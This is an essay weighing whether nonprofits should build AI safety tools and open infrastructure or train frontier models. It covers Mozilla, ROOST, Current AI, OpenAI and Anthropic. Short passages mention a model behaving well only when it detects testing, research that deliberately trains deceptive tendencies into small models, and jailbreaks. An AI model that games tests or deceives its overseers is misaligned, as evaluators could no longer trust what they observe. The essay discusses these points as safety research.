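# Nonprofit strategy in AI: building safety tools or training frontier models

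## What nonprofits build in AI, and why they must choose

Nonprofits have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, with aims that range from keeping the technology safe to keeping it open to people outside the large companies. Most work with models that others have trained, by writing software, collecting data or running tests. A few train models themselves. Training a leading model costs far more than the other work, and it uses money and engineers that could have gone to other projects. A nonprofit that enters the field therefore has to decide early whether to train such models, and people who share the same aims disagree about whether it should.

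A clinic might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions about opening hours, medicines and symptoms. If it has no machine-learning staff, it can rent a language model from a company, pay by the amount of text, and hire a contractor to write the part that patients see. The rented model is a foundation model, which means that it is large, its maker trained it on broad data, and customers adapt it to many uses. The same model may also be writing code for a bank. It is also a frontier model if its general capability is at or near the highest that anyone has reached at the time. Models eventually lose that status, often within months in 2026.

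### The layers of an AI system

In 2024 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a report on "public AI". According to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*, the report gives examples of public alternatives at each level, from data and compute to applications and accountability tools. For the clinic's chatbot, a slightly finer division helps: compute, data, pretraining, post-training, guardrails, evaluation and applications.

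Compute means the chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run models. The clinic pays for a little of it with every reply. Few nonprofits could own a large data centre, but a group can negotiate for time on other people's machines and share it. The US government tried something similar with its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a partnership with companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia that gives researchers data and computing power.

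Data is the text, images and recordings from which a model learns. The clinic's model has probably learned from drug leaflets, medical papers and many web forums, in proportions its maker has not disclosed. A small group can do useful work on data without many chips. It can record speech in a language that is rare on the web, clear the rights to a library's books, or publish a cleaned collection for anyone to train on.

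Pretraining is the first and most general training, on a large body of data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. The computing work grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement of five small language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, gives figures that fit this pattern. The smallest model has 275 million parameters, and its pretraining on 423 billion tokens took about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and took sixteen such machines about a week, with 5.07 trillion tokens of pretraining. The largest model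 therefore had about ten times the parameters and twelve times the data, and used somewhat more than a hundred times the machine time.

A model with 2.7 billion parameters is small. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, calls open models with up to 4 billion parameters "tiny", its smallest size class. The classification appears in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its profile of one of the strongest current models.

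Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so a patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen might get three more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps a civil tone and tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. It usually needs much less compute than pretraining, and a group can post-train a model that someone else pretrained. Ai2 post-trained even its smallest Olmicro models and reported substantially better mathematical reasoning for relatively little compute.

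What the maker publishes determines how freely outsiders can do any of this. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. With such a model, the clinic could run its chatbot on its own server, so patients' messages would not need to leave the building. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Olmicro's release included 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

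The extra material matters most to people who want to know why a model fails. Suppose the chatbot confuses two drugs. A researcher with the weights can look for what goes wrong inside the model. If she also has the data, she can check whether the training text ever mentioned the second drug, and the checkpoints let her find out when the confusion began. Independent researchers have used open releases from Ai2 to find gaps in medical knowledge and other problems. Openness also comes in degrees, and the scoring scheme in Artificial Analysis' *All indexes* awards up to six of its 18 points for disclosing the pretraining and post-training data.

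Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets white-box access, meaning they can examine the weights and the model's internal activity as well as its answers. For a closed model, outsiders need the company's permission to do this. Without permission, a tester can only type questions and read the answers.

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block or flag its inputs, outputs or actions. The clinic might want one that detects messages about suicide and passes them to a nurse, and another that holds back any reply containing a dose. If the chatbot can also change bookings, a further check could stop it from cancelling an appointment before the patient confirms. A list of forbidden words is enough for some of this, but it would miss a suicidal patient who never uses the word. For that, the clinic needs a guard model, which is a model (often a small one) trained to decide what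 the guardrail should block or flag. A nonprofit can build guardrails and guard models without access to the main model's weights, because it only needs the text that goes in and out.

A developer can offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply.

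Evaluation means finding out what a system actually does. An evaluation harness is software that runs standard tests on many models in the same way. Keeping the conditions the same is the hard part. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, so two testers who chose different settings could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A careful clinic would use a harness to test its candidate models under identical conditions, perhaps with HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that appears in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and then add fifty real questions from its own reception desk. Outside groups also test frontier models before release. For Claude Fable 5.2, they included the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the nonprofit METR, according to Hindustan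 Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

The application is the part the patient uses, including the chat window, the link to the appointment book, and the contractor's standing instructions for the model. Nonprofits can build applications for people no company finds it worthwhile to serve.

Two broader terms each cover more than one of these layers. Safety tooling is software that people use to test, monitor, filter or inspect AI systems. It includes guardrails and harnesses, but also, for example, a program that watches the clinic's chat logs for a sudden run of odd replies. Open infrastructure is shared software, data, standards and computing that anyone may use and build on. If the contractor built the chatbot from a free guard model, a public test set and a free library for switching between model suppliers, most of what he used was open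 infrastructure.

### Legal form and money

A group's legal form partly determines what it can afford to build. Most of the nonprofits in this dispute are American. The IRS, the US tax authority, exempts a charity from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code only if it is set up and run exclusively for exempt purposes, such as science or education, and only if none of its earnings go to a private shareholder or individual. Under the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* guidance, the charity also must not operate for the benefit of its founder or the founder's family.

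A nonprofit can still charge for its services, pay reasonable salaries and end the year with a surplus, but the surplus has to go back into its purpose. Nonprofits get their income from gifts (which American donors can generally deduct from their taxes), grants and contracts, and sometimes an endowment, a fund whose returns pay for the work.

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, unlike a start-up such as Reflection AI, which trains open-weight models. Reflection held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, and struck billion-dollar deals for computing power, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. Investors at that price would get about a tenth of the company, which they would buy because it might one day be worth much more. A nonprofit can borrow, but then it needs income to repay the loan.

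A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose as well as profit. Despite its name, it can sell shares and pay dividends like any other company. The law in Delaware, where many large American companies register, defines it as a "for-profit corporation" intended to produce a public benefit and to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner. Under the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. Under the same section, the public-benefit provisions give directors no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit. If the clinic's supplier had "safe AI for humanity" in its charter, that alone would not give the patients a claim against its directors.

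Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation can sell shares based on the profits it expects, and this difference matters more as training costs rise. When the next model costs several times as much as the last, a nonprofit must find a larger donor or a government contract, or set up a company beneath it that takes investors' money. Those investors have a financial claim on the company that donors don't have. Mozilla and OpenAI both have companies beneath a nonprofit, though they use them very differently.

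### The organisations that recur

- Mozilla works mainly on applications and guardrails, with companies that write open-source tools for using other people's models.
- ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, works on guardrails and makes free software with which online platforms find and review harmful material.
- Current AI, which governments, foundations and companies launched at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, funds data and other open infrastructure.
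- Ai2, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, pretrains and post-trains fully open models.
- EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers, works on data, pretraining and evaluation; its Pythia models of 2023 were the pattern for Olmicro.
- LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to train a new kind of model for the guardrail layer.
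- METR works on evaluation, and measures above all what frontier models can do on their own.
- The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and so has its stake in the pretraining and post-training of frontier models.

### Who trains the strongest models

At the end of November 2026, companies hold all the leading places in AI. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five positions. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis ranks it first with 65 points. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its "new frontier model". Fable's narrow lead depends on the maximum effort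 setting, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*; one setting lower, the top models tie at 62.

The leader was different on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in Arena's general ranking for the last full week of November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the top ten. New models also come out quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve major closed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 from those companies over the year.

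Companies lead among open-weight models too. On the October index, the best models with published weights came from two Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and scored 32 against the leader's 58. Moonshot, also Chinese, had a model at 46 but had not yet released its weights. The nonprofits that train models mostly have other goals. Ai2, for example, built Olmicro for researchers with modest hardware and compares it with other small open models.

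### Four positions and three questions

Mozilla and ROOST represent the view that a nonprofit should leave frontier training to others and build the tools, guardrails and open infrastructure around the models. OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that a nonprofit should train the most capable systems itself, so that the people in charge of them would owe investors no return. Ai2 and EleutherAI train models behind the frontier and publish everything so that anyone can study and adapt them. LawZero argues that a nonprofit should train a different kind of model, one that evaluates what other AI systems are about to do.

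Much of the disagreement is about whether a nonprofit can afford frontier training, and how much safety tools can do when someone else controls the model. The rest is about which path gives a nonprofit influence and credibility with the companies and governments that make the decisions.

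## The case for building tools and infrastructure around the models

A nonprofit with $10 million could pay about thirty engineers for a year, but it could not train a rival to Claude Fable 5.2. People who want nonprofits to build tools argue that those engineers would achieve more by building them around other people's models.

### Where a small budget goes furthest

Proponents of building tools and infrastructure start with how much others are already spending. Suppose that each doubling of a field's funding brings the same benefit. The value of a gift then depends on the proportion by which it raises the total. An extra $10 million raises the budget of a $50 million field by a fifth, but that of a $5 billion field by only 0.2%. The next dollar is worth k/S, where S is the money already in the field and k is proportional to the value of a doubling. If k is the same in both fields, the $10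 million does about ninety times as much good in the smaller one.

Real budgets differ by about that much. ROOST launched with $28 million, while Reflection AI alone sought $2.5 billion to train open-weight models.

The weakest part of the formula is k, because a field may be small precisely because little in it works, in which case even a large proportional increase in funding achieves little. The formula also assumes that progress rises smoothly with funding, but a group that can pay for only half of a frontier training run gets a model that is behind the frontier. This threshold strengthens the case for tools when the donor is small and weakens it when the donor could pay for the whole run.

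Economists' standard explanation for why companies would leave such gaps is that they have too little incentive to produce public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can easily be kept from using. Free software under an open licence is one example. Suppose a program for reviewing abuse reports costs $2 million to write and would save each of 200 online platforms $50,000. Together they would save $10 million, but no single platform would save enough to cover the cost of writing it, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so. A vendor could sell the program to all of them, though some of the smallest could not pay.

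This is roughly what has happened, according to *Coop 1.0*, ROOST's announcement of such a program. Large companies each solve the same problems alone, and small platforms can't afford the vendors' prices or the engineers. ROOST's launch letter called this a "market failure around safety technology." The large companies have also been cutting back, with platforms laying off many of their safety staff from 2023 on, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*.

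Tools can also remain useful after the models they work with are replaced. Companies release new models so often that a nonprofit that matched one would soon have to match another. Mozilla's tool Any-LLM, as the journalist Murad Hemmadi reported, lets developers swap one model for another, so the clinic's contractor could write the chatbot once and change suppliers later. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with ROOST, applies a policy that the platform supplies, so the platform can give the same policy to a better guard model if one appears.

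However, somebody has to maintain the software, and a tool without a maintainer may not last any longer than a model. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) lists the revival of "orphaned but critical projects" among ROOST's work in its first year.

The last argument is that an organisation with no model to sell can work with everyone. A company that bought its guardrails from a competitor might have to show that competitor where its own product fails. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Roblox together as partners. But Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord also founded ROOST, according to a partner's post on ROOST's site, so ROOST seems more likely to be neutral between these companies than independent of them.

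### Mozilla's plan for an open stack

Mozilla has turned these ideas into a strategy, which it set out in *Owners, not renters*. Mozilla fears that people will end up renting intelligence from companies that can change the terms whenever they like.

Mozilla concedes that closed systems are winning and thinks convenience is the reason. A developer who sends one request to a large provider can have a working prototype in minutes, because the chips, model, hosting, guardrails, monitoring and billing come in one package. Open versions of most of these exist, but they are spread across dozens of projects that don't work well together. Mozilla's essay says that its own writer has used closed systems for late-night side projects.

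If this diagnosis is right, open AI lacks integration, which a nonprofit can supply without training a model. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) called this work the "middle layer" of AI and judged that nobody had yet solved it the way Linux distributions did in the 1990s. A distribution packages the Linux operating system with the other programs a user needs. Mozilla said it wanted to connect thousands of contributors as a "switchboard", a term from its early mission statement, rather than be the main author of the alternative.

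The essay names four places where Mozilla thinks a push could still change what becomes normal:

- **Developer experience.** The tools that developers choose become the defaults for everyone else, and at present the fastest tools are closed.
- **Data.** Companies have treated the web as free to scrape. Mozilla expects a move to licensed data with a record of where it came from, and the systems for that are still unfinished.
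- **Models.** Only the biggest laboratories can afford the largest models, but small, specialised and multilingual ones are improving, and communities and countries could make their own.
- **Compute.** Mozilla calls this the choke point, and hopes for shared computing, national clouds and better use of idle chips.

Mozilla proposes an open stack with four layers. Developer interfaces, including guardrails, are at the top, followed by data standards, interchangeable models, and computing power spread across many owners. Mozilla wants many such stacks, with no single party in control.

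Mozilla's precedent is the combination of Linux (an operating system), Apache (a web server), MySQL (a database) and PHP (a programming language), which ran much of the early web and which anyone could combine for free. In Mozilla's view, they won because they became easier to use than the commercial alternatives and let developers build things that no commercial platform would have prioritized.

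The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mozilla draws. Linux and MySQL were full substitutes for commercial products, whereas a guardrail is an addition to one. An equivalent set in AI has to include an open model, which Mozilla is counting on others to train. Linux also cost very little to copy and run. In AI, each additional user adds a noticeable computing cost, as Mozilla noted in its 2025 strategy.

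### Evidence from 2026

Mozilla has since tried to measure the problem in its first *State of Open Source AI* report, published on 14 July 2026 according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. Mozilla reported that 79% of the developers surveyed by the research firm SlashData use open models, but only 51% have put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData attributes the gap to missing infrastructure, since deployment of open models is hardly higher in larger companies.

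That fits Mozilla's diagnosis, but weaker performance on difficult tasks could produce the same figures. Closed models still lead on reasoning and complex work by AI agents, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. (Carey puts the survey at 1,494 developers, while Mozilla says more than 950.)

Mozilla also says the performance gap between open and closed models has narrowed to 3%. This is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' October index, where the best open-weight models scored 32 and the leading model scored 58. The two measures cover different tasks at different dates, and Open Source For You cites outside analysts who note that Mozilla's average does not account for a "jagged frontier". Better tools could close a 3% gap in usefulness, but probably not the gap on the October index.

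By Mozilla's count, open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use but bring in only 4% of the revenue. That gives companies a weak commercial reason to keep training them, which is a risk for Mozilla because its stack depends on somebody doing so.

The finding that most helps toolmakers is Mozilla's report that changing the agentic harness can affect performance more than switching the model. The agentic harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do, and is different from an evaluation harness. Mozilla also reports that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. An approval button that people press without reading is a poor safeguard, and an outside group could design a better one without access to the model's weights.

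A framework for openness that Mozilla helped to write applies similar reasoning to safety. Mark Surman, who co-wrote the framework, explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that a model's risk also depends on where people deploy it, what safeguards surround it and who governs it. Nobody can therefore judge a model's safety from its weights alone.

Mozilla put this strategy into practice in Firefox in September 2026, when it announced that Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, would come to Smart Window. Smart Window is a browser AI assistant, still in testing, that helps people with long searches and finds pages they have closed. Mozilla chose the model after evaluating it for this use, partly because it handles several languages well. The arrangement covers the US, Canada and France, with Britain and Germany expected later in the year, according to Mint's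 *Mistral aims to grow AI consumer base through Mozilla partnership*.

Mozilla got a multilingual assistant without paying to train one. Mistral got access to a browser with about 200 million monthly users, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the interviewer that Mistral earns money from the text its models process there. Users can still pick other models, but Mistral's will be the recommended one, and Mozilla itself argues that defaults decide what most people use. The deal therefore made Mozilla less neutral between model companies, though it also showed how useful that neutrality could be.

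### What ROOST has built

ROOST, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has the best-documented use of any organisation in this group. Most of its software began as other companies' code. Discord, a chat platform, donated the code for a program called Osprey, and ROOST acquired another, Coop, from Cove, as François recounts.

Osprey applies rules to the stream of events on a platform, such as new accounts, posts and name changes. The social network Bluesky adopted it while growing from about 15 million users to 39 million in under a year. *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, a ROOST case study by Chang, reports that Bluesky's safety analysts could previously see a new kind of abuse but had to ask an engineer to write each rule into the code. With Osprey, they write the rules themselves. One rule of about twenty lines, aimed at accounts that sell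 T-shirts, labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a high-risk country and uses a known spam domain.

At Bluesky, Osprey handled more than 45 million events and triggered over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Bluesky's analysts went from creating 13 new rules a month to 22, and the company expected to save around $70,000 a year on data storage. By the release of version 1.1 in 2026, ROOST said Osprey was handling more than 50 million events a day across Bluesky and other organisations.

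These figures come from the maker of the software and measure activity. They show that a large platform relies on Osprey every day, and many free tools have no such user. They don't show how many of the 100,000 actions were correct or how much abuse got through. Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* reports that 360 million people use platforms that run open source safety tools. That figure should be read with the same caution, because it counts everyone on the platforms, including people who never encountered a spammer.

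Coop handles the step after Osprey, sending flagged posts to human reviewers with the context they need for a decision and recording the outcomes. It can also report child sexual abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports. The messaging platform Kyodo credits Coop with catching threats the platform had previously missed. Another adopter, which ROOST does not name, estimates that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95%. The ROOST project page also lists Notion and Musubi as users.

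The two programs do not yet work together, but ROOST is building the connection. ROOST also treats the accuracy of the detection tools that feed them as an open question. On 10 November 2026 it announced independent research into how well tools detect child sexual abuse material.

ROOST also distributes guard models that others have trained, including Mistral's Shieldstral, several from Roblox, and one for suicide prevention from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Mila's model would suit the clinic's chatbot. Most of ROOST's work, though, deals with what people do on online platforms, sometimes with AI's help. A donor who worries mainly about a very capable AI agent acting against its instructions would find little in Osprey or Coop that addresses that risk.

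### Current AI and the potluck

Current AI is a nonprofit with more money and a shorter record. It has $400 million in commitments from backers including France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). It hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years.

Current AI's first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot released in July 2026 as part of a twelve-month project called AI Potluck. The project's *AI built and owned by the public* sets the goal of a product "assembled entirely out of open source components". Contributors built the chatbot in seven weeks. It is designed to avoid presenting itself as a person. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, view the tools at work during a conversation, and delete all their data with one click. Current AI could make these choices about the application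 without changing the underlying model.

That model is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Current AI chose it after comparing the available open-weight models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and range of languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The article describes a working prototype but gives no number of users. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* has since introduced version 0.2.

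Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, attributes the fast seven-week timeline to the quality of the open components already available. The largest was a complete language model that public institutions had trained. Using such a model is a good bargain for a nonprofit, as long as universities and governments keep paying for models like Apertus.

### Free guardrails and borrowed models

Critics can point out that model companies now give safety tools away, which makes it harder to argue that the market underprovides them. Mozilla's own essay lists guardrails as part of the closed package. Mistral AI released Shieldstral with open weights in August 2026. According to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), OpenAI helped other companies apply gpt-oss-safeguard and a second tool, ModAPI, at a child-safety hackathon.

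This is a good objection to a nonprofit that plans to train another general guard model, but it is weaker against Coop. A guard model can score a message, but the clinic or platform still needs somewhere to send the message, a person to review it and a record of the decision. Companies also choose which guard models to give away, and François found that some of the most urgently needed open components, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025. ROOST in effect responds by packaging and maintaining what companies donate and spending its own money on what is missing.

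Dependence on other people's models is the more serious problem, and Mozilla acknowledges this risk. Its 2025 strategy lists as a threat a future in which large American and Chinese companies stop releasing open models and no public one replaces them. Mozilla says its strategy would then be "obsolete / outflanked".

Existing tools can keep working with models that people have already downloaded, because a company cannot recall the weights. Software such as Any-LLM makes it easier to switch suppliers, and Apertus shows that public institutions can train a usable model. But the downloaded models would become outdated. After a few years, developers might have to choose between an old open model with excellent tools and a much stronger closed one, and Mozilla's diagnosis suggests that most would take whichever was easier.

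Mozilla also has its own weaknesses to fix. In the same strategy, it admitted that it had a limited number of people with AI experience and a mixed record of turning ideas into results, and that it had "yet to become a player in its own right" in open source AI. It has large reserves, so money is not the main constraint.

### What Firefox's success implies

Mozilla says it wants to do for AI what it did for the web. By its account, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95% of the browser market twenty-five years ago, and Firefox brought that down to 55% within a few years.

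But Firefox succeeded as a rival browser, not by making Internet Explorer safer from outside, so people who disliked Microsoft's product could stop using it altogether. Mozilla does not draw the obvious inference that today's equivalent might be a rival model. If it is, Mozilla's best-known success is evidence against its present strategy.

The inference holds only if the model is today's equivalent of the browser, but Mozilla gives that role to AI agents. It calls them "Layer 8", a new layer between a person and everything else on the internet, and wants one that acts in the user's interest, as a browser does when it blocks advertisements. In this comparison the model is more like a website, which somebody else supplies and the browser fetches. Firefox changed the web without owning the websites, and a harness that chose between models and limited what they could do might have a similar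 effect. Smart Window is an early attempt at such a harness.

The better comparison depends on how much of an AI system's behaviour the surrounding software can change. A browser can remove an advertisement and leave the article intact, whereas a harness can block a bad answer or send the question to another model but has no good answer to show if every available model makes the same mistake. The Firefox precedent therefore supports Mozilla's work on privacy and choice more than it supports the idea that outside tools can make any model safe.

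### Safety work that tracks capability

Another objection to much of what people call AI safety is that stronger models do better on most tests, including many safety tests. A group could therefore spend years on a safety problem that larger models would have solved anyway, or present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) called the latter "safetywashing".

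The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model always did better on the safety test, and 0 would mean no relation.

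The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for several well-known tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) did not improve reliably with capability. The correlation was strongly negative on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a safer model knows less. The paper concludes that safety researchers should report these correlations and concentrate on problems that do not shrink as models improve.

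The models in the study are now more than two years old, and the numbers could be different for current ones. The study also tested models, whereas Osprey is a rules engine, and a rule against T-shirt spam doesn't make any language model more capable. The results even give toolmakers some support, because greater capability helped least with misuse, which many guardrails are meant to block.

The criticism applies more strongly to Mozilla's developer tools. If a better harness can improve performance more than a better model does, then a nonprofit that gives away a better harness is also making AI more capable, for careless and malicious users as well as for clinics. Mozilla would accept much of this, since it wants more people to have capable AI. A donor who is paying for safety should ask whether a particular tool provides safety or capability. The donor could start with Ren and colleagues'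 method, running the tool with weaker and stronger models to see whether the safety gain remains when capability is held constant.

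## The case for a nonprofit at the frontier

A nonprofit that wants to test a safety tool on both weaker and stronger models has to get access to the strongest ones from the companies that made them. Some people think it should train its own instead. The best-known attempt to do this began in December 2015, when a group of engineers and investors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and they wanted a leading research institution that would then put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Amazon Web Services and others committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

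In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI explained why it would build AI as well as advise on it. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It said that to be effective, it had to be on the "cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." The Charter gives no argument for this claim, and the fullest one came from a company five years later.

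Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with investors and customers, so its case for working on frontier models does not automatically apply to a nonprofit. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models, and that this takes an institution that can both work with large models and put safety first. Anthropic says this is a major reason why it exists. The claim about research applies equally to a nonprofit, because it concerns the models and not their owner. A nonprofit could also argue that it would be better at putting safety first, because it has no investors expecting a return. But Anthropic pays for its work with large models by selling shares and services, so that part of its case does not carry over. Anthropic also wants practice at putting new safety research into real systems quickly, and a nonprofit with few users would get less of that practice.

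### Research that needs the strongest models

Anthropic gave several reasons why small models are not enough for safety research. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. For example, a model could not behave well just for tests unless it could tell when it was being tested. Some safety methods also work only on large models. These include debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge, and constitutional AI, in which an AI gives much of the training feedback by following written principles. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow, because the models they worry about most don't exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on them could produce convincing evidence.

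But a model can be large without being at the frontier. The best open-weight models of 2026 are stronger than those Anthropic had in 2023, so an outside group can now study debate or constitutional AI on a model it has downloaded. It is harder to use open models to study new dangers. If a behaviour first appears in this month's best closed model, outsiders may have to wait many months for an open model that shows it, while the public is already using the closed one. The main benefit of a nonprofit at the frontier would be that it could study the behaviour during those months.

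The value of the time depends on the research. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* claims that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. But Anthropic's safety research in 2023 relied partly on small ones. Its researchers had made progress in understanding how small language models work internally. They also planned to train deceptive tendencies into models too weak to do harm. They ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm, so a frontier model would have been the wrong choice for that experiment.

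This argument requires deep access to a model, but usually not training one from scratch. Anthropic maintains in a footnote that safety researchers have to develop AI systems internally because they can't work on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by sending requests to someone else's model. A company could permit all three by giving outsiders white-box access and the right to train the model further. Only research on pretraining clearly needs more than this. But the company can refuse, or withdraw its permission if the results embarrass it. METR and the AI Security Institute, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release with Anthropic's permission.

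### Setting habits for the industry

A developer can also influence its competitors by adopting a safeguard first. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. It hoped other companies would copy and improve on its safeguards in a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed and say the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

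Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, explains the effect on laws by arguing that, in the current political climate, it is much easier for regulation to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). A developer therefore has to adopt a practice first, which advocates can't do.

However, Karnofsky developed the basic idea for such policies together with the evaluators at METR. METR needed a developer to adopt the idea but didn't have to be one itself. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down. A nonprofit laboratory that sold very little could show that a safeguard works but would have trouble showing that a company could afford it. The argument therefore requires a cautious developer at the frontier, but gives only a weak reason for that developer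 to be a nonprofit.

### Stopping and sharing

Only a developer can stop its own training run or decide who gets the finished model, so a nonprofit has to train models to make these decisions. The argument for having a nonprofit make them holds only if the right decision will sometimes cost investors money, a board without investors is free to make that decision, and the board would do so.

OpenAI's Charter contains the clearest promise of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company could hardly promise this to its investors, because it might have to give up the product they had paid for just before it became valuable. In 2015 OpenAI also promised to share any patents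 with the world and strongly encouraged its researchers to publish, though by 2018 it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

Companies do sometimes delay releasing a model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Investors did not prevent this, although the delay would have cost Anthropic more if it had already had customers waiting.

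A nonprofit also has to satisfy the people it depends on, including donors, chip suppliers, and staff who could earn more elsewhere. An early mission page from OpenAI described 60 employees committed to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain", but it would be hard to expect the same of several thousand.

OpenAI's later history is a reason not to rely on its original promise. It removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The word is also gone from its founding announcement. In the copy published on the day of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), AI is to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's current page has only "as possible". In April 2026, OpenAI issued new principles that omit the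 promise to step aside, according to *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (index.vn), although the Charter containing that promise stayed on OpenAI's website. A laboratory that begins as a nonprofit may have a different structure by the time it has to keep such a promise.

### A counterweight to a few companies

In its Charter, OpenAI also committed to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If a few companies own all the strongest models, a government or hospital that dislikes their terms can't get an equally strong model elsewhere. A frontier laboratory that answered to the public would give such customers an alternative, and the companies might then offer better terms to keep their business.

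Access to a company's model does not provide this alternative, because the company can raise the price or withdraw the model. An open-weight model partly does, since nobody can recall the weights, but it gives little leverage in a negotiation if it is much weaker than the company's model. The argument therefore requires someone outside the leading companies to train a model close to the frontier. That laboratory would also hold a lot of power, so people who want one have to decide who should control it.

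### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

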